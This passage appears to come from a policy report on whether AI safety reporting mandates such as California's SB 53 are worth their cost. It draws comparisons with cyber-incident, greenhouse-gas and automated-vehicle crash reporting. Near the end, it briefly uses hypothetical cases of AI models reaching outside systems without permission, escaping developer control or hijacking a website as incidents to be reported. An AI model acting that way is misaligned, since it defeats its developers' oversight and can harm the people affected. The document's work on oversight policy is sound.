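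Suppose the hypothetical mandate makes developers slightly more careful and cuts the chance of the hazard from 10% to 9%. With a possible loss of $60 billion, that saves $0.6 billion on average, even if no official reads the reports. The table compares this with the value of the reports under the assumptions used earlier.

| Government's response | Information benefit alone | Direct benefit alone | Both together |
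|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts, before any harm occurs | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.84 billion |
| Acts 30% of the time, before any harm occurs | $0.78 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.27 billion |
| Acts 30% of the time, after half the loss | $0.15 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.71 billion |

The information benefit is more than four times the direct benefit if government responds perfectly, but only a quarter of the direct benefit in the last row. Delay and a weak response do not reduce the direct benefit, as long as developers become more careful as soon as the mandate applies.

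The two benefits interact, so adding separate estimates of them gives the wrong total. In the first row, the sum would be $3.2 billion, which overstates the mandate's value of $2.84 billion by $0.36 billion. The total is lower because reducing the hazard leaves fewer dangerous models for the reports to catch and more harmless ones that could raise false alarms. With the hazard at 9%, the reports are worth $2.24 billion.

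When the potential loss is larger, the information benefit and direct risk reduction can reinforce each other. If the loss would be $200 billion, a regulator without reports imposes the strict rule. The rule prevents all the harm, so extra care by developers saves nothing by itself. But with reports, the regulator can skip the rule when there is no alarm, and extra care makes skipping it safer. This raises the value of the reports from $2.4 billion to $3.06 billion.

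The fall from 10% to 9% is the least supported number, since nobody has measured how an AI reporting law affects the chance of a catastrophe. For the direct benefit to match the information benefit, the mandate would have to cut the hazard from 10% to about 5.7% in the first row, 8.7% in the second, and 9.75% in the third. A one-third reduction, like the one in the water study, would be worth $2 billion, which is less than the information benefit in the first row but far more than in the others.

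The direct effect could also be harmful, because a duty to disclose might discourage testing, or warnings might make rivals hurry. If the hazard rose from 10% to 10.25% as a result, the extra harm would cost $0.15 billion and cancel almost all the benefit in the last row.

For California's and New York's current laws, direct risk reduction is probably the stronger justification. The confidential reports they require go to offices that cannot restrict a model, and a legislature would need months to respond. If such a mandate cost $500 million, the reports in the last row would be worth far less than that, while even a modest change in developers' conduct would be worth at least that much. But this conclusion depends on government responding slowly, which legislators can change. With the conditional rule described earlier, the reports alone were worth about $2.2 billion, and a mandate would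 need to cut the hazard by more than a third to provide the same benefit directly.

### Four positions on reporting mandates

Supporters of gathering information first can fairly object that the table counts only one decision by one government, although others can use the same reports. If the reports informed four equally important decisions, the information benefit in the last row would rise to $0.6 billion, equal to the direct benefit. The supporters' best argument is that developers and officials do not yet know which precautions work, and more effort on ineffective precautions won't make a company safer. Their position is strongest when the reports go to an agency with power to act, and weakest when a legislator uses it to delay a decision that the evidence already supports.

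Others would impose substantive safety duties first. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to "bite the bullet" and work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response. Bui's findings also support this view, because they suggest that people have underrated conventional pollution controls. The hypothetical strict rule costs too much to impose on a 10% risk, but a cheaper duty might not. If basic security and containment cost $2 billion and halved the hazard, they would save $3 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. If passing a reporting law made legislators 20 percentage points less likely to adopt that duty, the expected loss would be $0.2 billion, more than the reports are worth in the last row. California's experience is mildly reassuring, since the state recommended baseline standards within 14 months of passing SB 53.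 But somebody has to know which safeguards would halve the hazard. Where nobody does, a fixed duty could make developers spend heavily on the wrong protection.

Opponents of any mandate doubt both benefits. The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a duty to disclose can discourage testing. R Street Institute's *Imposing mandatory disclosure policies on businesses is a popular tool* argues that such policies rarely achieve their intended outcomes and can impose severe costs. Its example is the New York Fashion Act, which would fine a company 2% of its annual revenue for incomplete disclosure, or nearly $500 million for H&M. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, complained that EPA kept expanding the Toxics Release Inventory without a thoughtful examination of its claimed success. Later research showed that this criticism was reasonable.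 If developers did not change their conduct, a mandate costing $500 million would produce a net loss of $350 million in the last row. The same mandate would be worthwhile if it cost $50 million, so the opponents' case depends on showing that compliance is expensive or that the law does harm. SB 53's fines are also much smaller than the one in R Street's example.

The fourth position is that if a company exposes people to a danger they did not choose, they are entitled to know about it, whether or not the knowledge changes anyone's behaviour. This moral claim doesn't depend on either benefit. It appears in the name of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. Weil and colleagues distinguish laws with a specific goal, such as reducing obesity, from open-government policies that treat access to information as an end in itself.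 On this view, low readership of safety reports would be no objection to requiring them, just as low attendance is no argument for holding trials in secret.

A right to know supports different laws from the other positions. It favours publication over confidential reporting, so California's exemption of incident reports from its public-records law would need a strong justification. If AI agents hijacked a website, its owner would have a claim to be told, even if regulators learned nothing new from the report. The right has limits, because publishing a security flaw before it is fixed could endanger the people the right is meant to respect. It also gives little guidance on how much to spend or whether developers should test for unknown risks. A legislator who relies on this right should say so, because a calculation of expected harm cannot show whether people have it.

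## Presenting an information rule for cost-benefit review

A federal agency that wanted to require reports from AI developers would have to defend the rule to economists at the White House. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of significant regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews each assessment before the agency can publish the rule. State laws such as SB 53 don't go through this process, but the regulations implementing a federal version probably would.

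### What Circular A-4 requires

OMB first issued its instructions for these assessments, Circular A-4, in 2003 and replaced them with a new version in November 2023. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft, thought research had advanced enough by then to warrant a substantial update. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new version and restore the old one. Robinson points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB had left a similar 2023 circular on federal spending in place. As of December 2026, the 2003 version applies to regulations.

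The change makes a rule with distant or global benefits harder to justify. The 2023 version set a default discount rate of 2% and kept a recommendation to consider global effects, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7% and focuses on U.S. effects. A dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 82 cents today at 2%, but 51 cents at 7%.

Under the 2003 circular, an agency should describe the main uncertainties and show how they affect the result. If a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, it should also do a formal probability analysis. When uncertainty could change the conclusion, the agency should consider more research before it regulates, and it can analyse deferral as an option. It then weighs what it would learn against the cost of delay, including harm to the public. OMB recommends value-of-information methods for this. An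 agency that regulates without further research should explain why more information would cost more than it is worth.

OMB wrote that advice for agencies deciding whether to study a problem before regulating it. An information mandate is itself a way to study the problem, so the agency has to show that the information is worth more than it costs. Agencies can use the same methods to show this, but seldom do so.

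Agencies can instead follow the circular's advice for benefits they can't quantify, which is to describe them, explain why there is no figure, and say which matter most. They can also do a break-even analysis, which OMB calls a threshold analysis, to find how small these benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

The January 2025 order that restored the 2003 circular also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, and to offset the new rule's cost. Benefits don't count towards the offset, so even an excellent estimate of an information rule's value would not help an agency meet that requirement. Rules on national or homeland security are exempt, and an agency might be able to classify an AI reporting rule as one of these.

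### The test of practical utility

The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, and approval lasts for at most three years. OMB presumes that a rule addressed to most of an industry meets the ten-company minimum, so a rule for frontier developers would probably need approval even if it covered fewer than ten companies.

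OMB must decide whether the agency needs the information for its work and whether the information has "practical utility", which OMB's regulations define as actual rather than theoretical usefulness. The information must be accurate and reliable enough to use, and the agency must be able to process it in time.

An agency with nobody to read the reports should fail this test. But an agency could pass it with reports that officials read carefully and that never affect a decision. The test covers the quality of the signal and the agency's capacity to handle it, but not whether any result would cross the decision threshold. An agency could make a stronger case by naming the finding that would change its choice. When the agency requests renewal after three years, OMB could ask whether that finding ever appeared.

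### Three federal information rules

Three rules show what agencies have submitted in practice. They come from the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and EPA.

| | Advanced AI models (Commerce, proposed 2024) | Cyber incidents (CISA, proposed 2024) | Greenhouse gases (EPA, 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | At most 15 companies | About 316,000 organisations | About 10,000 facilities and suppliers |
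| **Estimated cost** | 5,000 hours of companies' time a year | $244.6 million a year | $132 million in the first year, then $89 million a year |
| **Stated benefits** | Knowing whether the defence industry can rely on AI models | Earlier warnings, faster repairs, better understanding of attackers | Better climate policy, public scrutiny of emissions |
| **Treatment of benefits** | Description | Description, with a break-even analysis discussed but not completed | Description and a review of earlier studies |
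| **Fate** | Abandoned | Still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026 | EPA proposed to end most of it in 2025 |

None of the three agencies estimated the value of the information. EPA's later study of toxicity tests shows that a federal agency can do so with suitable data, but that study compared testing methods and did not support a reporting rule.

### Reports on advanced AI models

The Commerce Department's proposal covered companies that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted, or to acquire a very large computing cluster. Every quarter, they would have reported any such plans for the following six months or confirmed that they had none, as AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes. The department would then have given companies 30 days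 to answer questions about security, ownership of model weights and safety test results.

The department came closer than many agencies to naming a decision. It wanted to know which models were reliable and secure enough for defence products, and whether the government needed to invest or intervene to get better ones. But it didn't specify which test result would lead to which action, or estimate how much the results would improve its choices.

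Its cost estimate was very low. At CISA's rate of $102 an hour for a general manager's time, 5,000 hours would cost about $0.5 million a year, or $34,000 for each of 15 companies. The figure leaves out the department's own staff, the risk of leaked secrets, and any tests that companies would skip to avoid reporting the results. The department expected only large technology companies to exceed the proposed threshold, which weakens the think tank ITIF's objection that the rule could burden open-source projects, whose contributors often work informally. The objection would become stronger as training gets cheaper.

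The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. An agency should account in its estimate for the chance that a reporting rule may be abandoned. If a decision is two years away and there is an even chance that a new administration will stop the reports before then, their expected value for that decision is halved.

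### Cyber incident reports

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after serious attacks on a software supplier and a fuel pipeline. Organisations in critical industries would have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA (2024) set out the costs and benefits in its proposed rule.

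It put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of this, and nearly three-quarters of industry's share would be for reading the rule. About 12.9 million organisations would each spend roughly a quarter of an hour finding out that the rule didn't apply to them, at a total cost of $432 million. Each incident report would take about three hours. A clear definition of who must report could therefore save more than a shorter form. An AI rule based on training compute would largely avoid the reading cost because so few companies are near the threshold.

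The government's share would be $1.2 billion. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year for the staff and computer systems to receive reports, analyse them and send warnings. The Commerce Department gave no comparable figure for AI. A reporting rule without such staff has a lower estimated cost but produces much less benefit.

CISA described the benefits in detail but did not put a dollar value on them. A report could reveal a software flaw that attackers were using, which would let the software's maker repair it and other companies protect themselves. The proposal restricted the use of the reports in regulatory action, so they would mostly improve companies' decisions about which flaws to fix first.

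CISA had some evidence of how companies respond to warnings. It cited research by the security company Bitsight, which found that companies were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA's alerts covered it. Part of that difference may be because CISA issues alerts about the most urgent flaws, which companies would have hurried to fix anyway. Still, CISA could have combined this evidence with its estimates of the number and cost of future incidents to calculate a rough value of information, with a wide range.

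CISA considered a break-even analysis instead. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, had previously compared the cost of security rules with the losses from a terrorist attack. CISA pointed out that cyber incidents are much more common, and asked the public for estimates of how many to expect and what they cost. It suggested comparing the rule's cost with a loss of $52 million per incident, but did not calculate how many incidents the rule would have to prevent to break even. That number depends heavily on which loss figure CISA uses.

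| Loss per incident | What the figure represents | Incidents the rule must prevent each year | Total yearly loss if every reported incident cost this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | A typical incident | 920 | $4.2 billion |
| $25 million | The average, which a few huge losses raise | 10 | $395 billion |
| $52 million | An incident worse than 95% of those on record | 5 | $822 billion |

CISA expected reports of about 15,800 incidents a year, apart from ransom payments. If these cost $52 million each on average, the total would be between 2% and 3% of the American economy, which suggests that $52 million is far too high. CISA reasonably expected reported incidents to cost more than typical ones, since only substantial incidents would qualify. If each cost $266,000, the rule would have to prevent about 6% of them, which is much harder to assume than preventing five a year. Incidents that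 the rule made less severe would also count.

The reports are also worth less if government already has similar ones. At a House hearing on the proposal, the chair said more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents were already in effect, according to the congressional transcript. CISA planned to let companies avoid duplicate reports where it could reach agreements with other agencies. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

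CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents is late. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) says that CISA had already missed the deadline in the law, and attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. According to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House, with deadlines set* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that CISA had added more technical detail to its existing form. By then, more than four years after Congress acted, no reports had been filed under the mandate.

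### Greenhouse gas reports

Of the three, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program is closest to the kind of information mandate discussed for AI. EPA created it in 2009, at Congress's direction, before setting any limits on greenhouse gases from factories and power plants. One main purpose was to inform later climate policy. Large facilities report their emissions every year, and EPA publishes the figures. EPA did not put a dollar value on the benefits in 2009. Instead, it reviewed studies of other reporting systems and described how the data could help officials, investors and the public.

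In September 2025 EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for almost every industry and suspend most of it for oil and gas until 2034. It estimated savings of up to $2.4 billion but put no dollar value on the information that would be lost. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, August 2026) describes the oil and gas industry as trying to weaken the methane reporting rules while saving the wider system, which it relies on.

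The federal government has meanwhile moved away from the decisions that the reports were meant to inform. On 14 September 2026 it repealed most of the greenhouse gas standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). Lyon (2026) reports in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* that EPA had also failed to release its annual inventory of national emissions two years in a row, and that researchers at the university produced one instead.

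If officials have decided not to regulate greenhouse gases whatever the data show, the reports have no value of information for their decisions. The reports may still have value for states, companies and researchers, or for a later administration that reconsiders. That administration could restart the programme but would have trouble reconstructing data for the missing years. An analysis of repeal that counts only the savings omits the reports' possible value to these other users and the difficulty of recovering the lost data.

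### A break-even for the AI example

In the hypothetical AI example, the response probability is hard to estimate, so a reviewer could reasonably ask how high it needs to be:

Required response probability = cost of the mandate ÷ value of the reports if government always acts

If the rule takes effect before any harm occurs and government always acts on the reports, they are worth $2.6 billion. A mandate that costs $50 million pays for itself if the response probability exceeds 1.9%. If half the loss occurs before the rule takes effect, the reports are worth $0.5 billion, and the response probability must exceed 10%.

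| Cost of the mandate | No loss before the rule | A quarter of the loss before the rule | Half the loss before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.9% | 3.2% | 10% |
| $200 million | 7.7% | 12.9% | 40% |
| $500 million | 19.2% | 32.3% | 100% |

Few reviewers would insist that the chance of a government response is below 1.9%. They could reasonably dispute 10%, and almost nobody would accept 100%. The $50 million is also an assumption. CISA expected to spend more than twice that amount each year handling the reports it receives. An AI office would receive far fewer reports, but people who can check tests of advanced models are expensive to hire.

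A single break-even figure can hide weaknesses elsewhere. Suppose government acts 30% of the time and half the loss comes early, so that the reports are worth $150 million. That is three times the mandate's cost, but the mandate still has to meet several other conditions. If only one assumption changes at a time, it breaks even only when:

- the chance of the hazard is at least 7.8% (the example assumes 10%);
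- the reports detect at least 53% of real hazards (the example assumes 70%);
- the false-alarm rate is no higher than 13.7% (the example assumes 10%).

The response probability could fall by two-thirds before the mandate failed the cost-benefit test, but the chance of the hazard could fall by only about a fifth. Smaller errors can also add up. With a 9% chance of the hazard and a 60% detection rate, the reports are worth $51 million, barely more than they cost. An agency should therefore publish break-even figures for all the important assumptions, including those that make its rule look fragile. If the mandate also made developers more careful, the break-even figures would be easier to meet.

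### How break-even analysis can mislead

An agency can make almost any rule pass cost-benefit review by dividing the rule's cost by the loss a catastrophe would cause. CISA quotes a passage from Circular A-4 suggesting that an agency work out how much a rule would have to reduce a catastrophe's probability. For a $50 million rule and a $60 billion loss, the required reduction is 0.083 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,200. For a $1 trillion loss, it is one chance in 20,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody could show that the rule fails to achieve it, even if the rule only made developers file every report twice.

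For an information rule, this method can also give the wrong answer about which dangers matter. The table compares the method's results with the value of the hypothetical reports, using the original assumptions and no delay.

| Loss if the hazard is real | Fall in probability needed to cover $50 million | Value of the reports if government always acts | Response probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
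| $20 billion | 0.25 percentage points | $0 | None is high enough |
| $60 billion | 0.083 percentage points | $2.6 billion | 1.9% |
| $100 billion | 0.05 percentage points | $5.4 billion | 0.9% |
| $200 billion | 0.025 percentage points | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.005 percentage points | $0 | None is high enough |

At a loss of $1 trillion, the reports are worth nothing to this decision, because the regulator should impose the strict rule whatever they contain. Yet dividing by the loss makes the mandate look best at that level. The break-even has to be the chance that the reports lead to a better choice, and an agency can't calculate that without naming the choice.

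The greenhouse gas programme is a real example. EPA estimates that repealing the power-plant standards will save up to $310 billion. A supporter of the reports could say that the programme's whole $2.4 billion cost would be worth paying if better data improved that one decision by only 0.8%. But most large power plants already report their carbon dioxide emissions to EPA under separate rules, so the programme may have added very little to that decision.

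Reviewers can guard against this by running the same break-even analysis on an obviously useless rule, such as the duplicate reports. If the useless rule passes too, the analysis provides no reason to adopt the real one. Break-even analysis is more informative when the agency can compare the required figure with experience, as with the 6% of cyber incidents that CISA's rule might have to prevent. It can also help an agency choose between versions of a rule. In the hypothetical example with half the loss coming early, a $200 million version needs a response probability of 40%, while a $50 million version needs only 10%. The more expensive version would have to be much more informative to justify its extra cost.

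Leaving the information benefits out causes the opposite error. The summary table in CISA's proposal lists a cost of $244.6 million a year and "N/A" for the dollar value of the rule's benefits. A reviewer who treats "N/A" as zero would reject the rule even if it cost a hundredth as much, and would reject any other rule that produces only information. Repealing such a rule would always look like a gain, because the reviewer would count the money saved but not the information lost.

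### Whether agencies should have to give a number

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House review office from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He accepts that agencies sometimes know too little to estimate a benefit. In those cases, break-even analysis gives what he calls a conditional justification, meaning that the rule is worthwhile if certain facts hold. In a passage that CISA quotes, Sunstein argues that stating those facts openly makes officials more accountable and can "promote testing and revisiting over time as new information becomes available". This suits an information mandate well, since its reports may help to show whether the facts hold. For example, a year of AI incident reports could show whether the false-alarm rate was closer to 10% or 30%.

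In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner go further and argue that agencies should estimate benefits even when the data are poor, then improve the estimates as they learn more. An official can't decide whether to adopt a rule from a break-even figure alone. If the required response probability is 10%, she still has to judge whether the actual probability is higher, which takes at least a rough estimate. On this view, she should write that estimate down so that others can challenge it.

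This is a strong argument for information mandates in particular. An agency that believes reports will improve its decisions has an opinion about how often it will act on them. If it won't say whether the figure is closer to 5% or 50%, reviewers have good reason to doubt that it has thought about the decision. Publishing the estimate also lets later reviewers compare it with what the agency did.

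There are also good reasons to be cautious about including a number. It can look more reliable than it is, and officials may keep repeating it long after people have forgotten it was a guess. Benefits that are easy to price may draw attention away from more important ones. An agency may also worry that a weak estimate will give opponents something to attack in court, but leaving the number out is legally risky too. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on the election of company directors, partly because the commission had neither adequately quantified some of the costs nor explained why it couldn't.

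A range avoids much of the false precision. At a 30% response probability, a $50 million mandate is worthwhile across the earlier range of expert estimates of the hazard, from 5% to 25%, provided the rule takes effect before any harm. If half the loss comes before then, the reports are worth nothing at a 5% chance of the hazard and $150 million at 10%. The agency would then have to defend its estimate of the hazard or find a way to act sooner. Calculating a break-even value only for the response probability would have shown neither problem, and a purely qualitative description would have made the two versions of the rule look the same.

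## Checking whether regulators used the reports

Once a mandate has run for a few years, a reviewer can check some of the estimates used to justify it. She can compare how often officials acted on a report with the response probability assumed in those estimates. This requires tracing reports to decisions, which is harder than counting the reports that arrived.

### Tracing a report to a decision

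The reviewer can pick a sample of reports and check whether an official used each one in an analysis, whether the analysis reached somebody with the power to act, and whether that person would have made the same choice without it.

How much a report helped depends on what the regulator would have done without it. Suppose a crash report leads a regulator to find a braking fault, and the resulting recall prevents 12 injuries a year. If drivers' complaints would have led to the same recall six months later, the report prevented only the six injuries that would have happened during the delay. If the regulator had already decided on the recall before receiving the report, the report prevented none.

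Officials may misremember what they would have done without the report, so the best evidence is a note of their provisional choice, written before they read it. Without such a note, the reviewer can compare the dates of the report and the decision, and check what officials already knew from complaints, journalists or other agencies.

She should also start from important decisions and work backward, because this reveals dangers that the reports missed. Her sample should include decisions to leave a product alone, since a reassuring report may have prevented an unnecessary rule.

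### The crash-reporting order

A reporting duty for automated vehicles has existed long enough to try this method on it. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, served a Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. Companies must report a crash only if the technology was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

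NHTSA has amended the order three times. The August 2021 amendment changed only how companies file, and another followed in April 2023. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The table shows its deadlines and the agency's estimates of the number of reports per year.

| Crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
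|---|---|---|
| **Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck** | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Vehicle towed away, with none of the above** | No report | 5 days |
| **Other property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or crashed alone** | No report | 15th of the following month |
| **Expected crash reports a year** | 3,704 | 5,425 |

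The deadlines start when a company learns of the crash. A company that breaks the order faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, far more than California's $1 million limit for each violation of SB 53.

NHTSA expects about 110 companies to submit 9,574 filings a year, including updates. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* puts the companies' labour cost at about $2.4 million a year. If preventing a death is worth roughly $12 million, the order would cover that cost by preventing one death every five years. Including NHTSA's own staff costs would raise the number of deaths it must prevent, but a reviewer would not need to find many improved decisions to justify the order.

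In May 2026 NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate the order's paperwork approval for another three years. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Which decisions the reports prompted

The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024), a federal records schedule, identifies NHTSA's defects investigators as the users of the order's reports. They work for the agency that can act on what they find.

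On its form for renewing a reporting requirement, OMB asks an agency to state the "actual use" it has made of the information. NHTSA answered that it uses the reports to evaluate whether manufacturers keep their vehicles free of dangerous defects, which states a purpose but doesn't identify an investigation or recall. In its May notice, the agency wrote that Level 2 reports had "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", again without naming one. A reviewer therefore has to look at individual cases to check how NHTSA used the reports.

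In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after using reports filed under the order to identify four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA would probably have heard about the death anyway, but without the order it might not have connected it with the three less serious crashes. Opening an investigation is only an intermediate decision, so a reviewer would still have to establish whether it made any car safer.

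A recall can be weak evidence that a regulator used the reports. *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (Shepardson, 2026) recounts that Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to its Autopilot system. NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot in August 2021, only weeks after issuing the order, but it did so because of crashes at emergency scenes going back to 2018, so it evidently did not need the order to start. Later reports may have strengthened its case or brought the recall forward, but to credit them, a reviewer would need to know which crashes NHTSA learned about only through the order.

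NHTSA's reasons for relaxing its reporting deadline also suggest what it would have known without the reports. In 2025, it extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. It also found that most companies contacted it outside the reporting system as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. The reports may therefore have added the least information about the most serious crashes. But companies might be less willing to volunteer this information if they didn't have to file a report within days.

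NHTSA used the reports to revise the order itself. After reading thousands of them, it concluded that reports of minor collisions seldom led to useful findings and that duplicate reports from several companies could cause confusion. In 2025 it stopped requiring many reports of both kinds. Together with other changes, this cut the estimated burden from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, though saving paperwork is a much smaller benefit than preventing crashes.

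Tracing NHTSA's recent priorities back to their sources makes the order look less useful. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's head said it was developing tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road. The plan followed incidents in which Waymo's driverless cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA was also pressing companies to stop their cars interfering with emergency crews. The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, because that is not a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA had declined to add near misses to the order because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. Its officials can learn about such events in other ways, but that is not a benefit of the order.

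### How a fatal crash went unreported for a month

On 3 March 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, and two people died. A state police officer investigating the crash contacted the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate vehicles. NTSB (2026) concluded that Ford learned of the crash when the board's investigators contacted the company on 4 April. Ford then filed its report with NHTSA. A reviewer who saw only that report might think the crash came to light because of the reporting order, when federal investigators already knew about it.

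The board also examined how Ford had learned of the 35 Level 2 crashes it reported between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives had told the company about at least 16 of them. Ford said it had learned of only two from data sent by the car, and in one of those the driver had also called. The board could not determine how Ford had learned of 11.

Ford averaged about eight reports a year, while NHTSA expects an average of 86 from each company that makes Level 2 systems. Ford's lower count does not show that its system is safer, because some companies have many more cars on the road and some receive crash data automatically within moments. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

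Companies also don't have to report their fleet size or mileage. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 4 million. The second has a fifth as many crashes but two and a half times the crash rate. When people commenting on the order asked for mileage, NHTSA replied that the order was an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and that investigators could request mileage later. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a few similar crashes can expose a fault whatever the total mileage, but it is less helpful for deciding whether automated cars are safe enough to allow more of them.

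NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that the Level 2 database probably does not reflect the full extent of crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, proposed requiring any company able to receive crash data to look for reportable crashes.

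NHTSA kept its rule that a company must report a crash once it has information about it from any source. This stops a company from ignoring a complaint or a news story, but, as with AI incident reporting, a company that receives no information doesn't have to report anything.

### Signs that a mandate is failing

A reviewer can often detect problems before tracing any decisions back to the reports. The table compares the crash-reporting order with California's SB 53 on five common signs of failure.

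| Sign of failure | Crash-reporting order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody reads the reports** | Staff have reviewed thousands and used them to revise the order | The state must review developers' incident reports, but need not publish what it did about each one |
| **No analysts** | Defects investigators are the intended users | The law names an office but does not say how many AI specialists it needs |
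| **Nobody can compare the data** | No mileage, and companies differ in how many crashes they detect | No measure of how much a model was used, or of events the developer decided not to report |
| **Confidentiality blocks outside use** | NHTSA publishes data monthly, but companies can ask it to withhold the description of the crash | Journalists cannot request incident reports, and the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
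| **Findings don't reach anyone with power** | The agency that receives the reports can act on defects | The office may forward reports to the legislature, but does not have to |

The order does best on the first two signs and the last. Failing on the last is probably the most damaging, because good analysis cannot make up for it. The power can also lapse, as it did when federal officials abandoned the climate rules that greenhouse gas reports were meant to inform.

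Confidentiality is a harder trade-off. Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely be able to hide the description of a crash on a public road, since researchers need it to understand the cause. The case for withholding details at first is stronger for AI incident reports, because some may contain information that would help an attacker. But an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality should still be able to read the full version, because otherwise only the office that received the report can judge whether it used the report well.

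### A review procedure for AI mandates

Legislators can make this kind of review much easier by planning it when they pass the mandate. A short procedure would have five parts:

1. Fix the questions in advance. A legislature considering mandatory containment standards might ask how many large developers had a model reach outside systems without permission while following their own safety framework. It should also record the answer that would change its decision, such as three developers in one year.
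2. Fund an office to answer them. Its analysts would log each report, their conclusion, and the official who received it, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.
3. Publish totals with a measure of use and a count of the events that developers decided not to report. For AI agents, the measure of use could be the number of hours they worked without supervision. With so few large developers, readers may guess which one had an incident, so the office may need to delay some details.
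4. Set a review date and choose an outside reviewer. She would trace a sample of reports forward and a sample of decisions backward, with access to confidential files, and publish her conclusions.
5. Agree on when to drop or strengthen a requirement. The legislature could drop an item that no analyst had used by the second review. It could strengthen one when an important incident reached officials by another route and a wider duty would have revealed it sooner.

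The rule for dropping requirements needs an exception for rare dangers. If a requirement has a 10% chance each year of producing a report that changes a decision, there is a 59% chance that it will produce no such report in five years. Five years without one is therefore not a good enough reason to drop the requirement.

Officials can test a reporting requirement with a drill. They could write a realistic report of a model escaping its developer's control, send it through the reporting system, and measure how long it takes to reach somebody who can order a response. A drill can reveal that staff don't know whom to call, but it can't show how often developers would detect a real escape.

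SB 53 includes parts of this procedure, such as yearly incident summaries and a yearly review of which models and developers the law should cover. But it does not set the questions the reports should answer, appoint an outside reviewer, or specify when to drop or strengthen an item. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which became public without a report under the law, would have met the procedure's test for strengthening an item.

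California could fix part of this with little effort by requiring the yearly summary to list each decision that a report informed, what officials would otherwise have done, and any serious incident they learned about from another source. The wording would need to be specific, because an agency asked how it used the reports can easily describe their purpose instead, as NHTSA did in its answer to OMB. If the legislature changed the law during 2027, the second summary, due in January 2028, could include this information.
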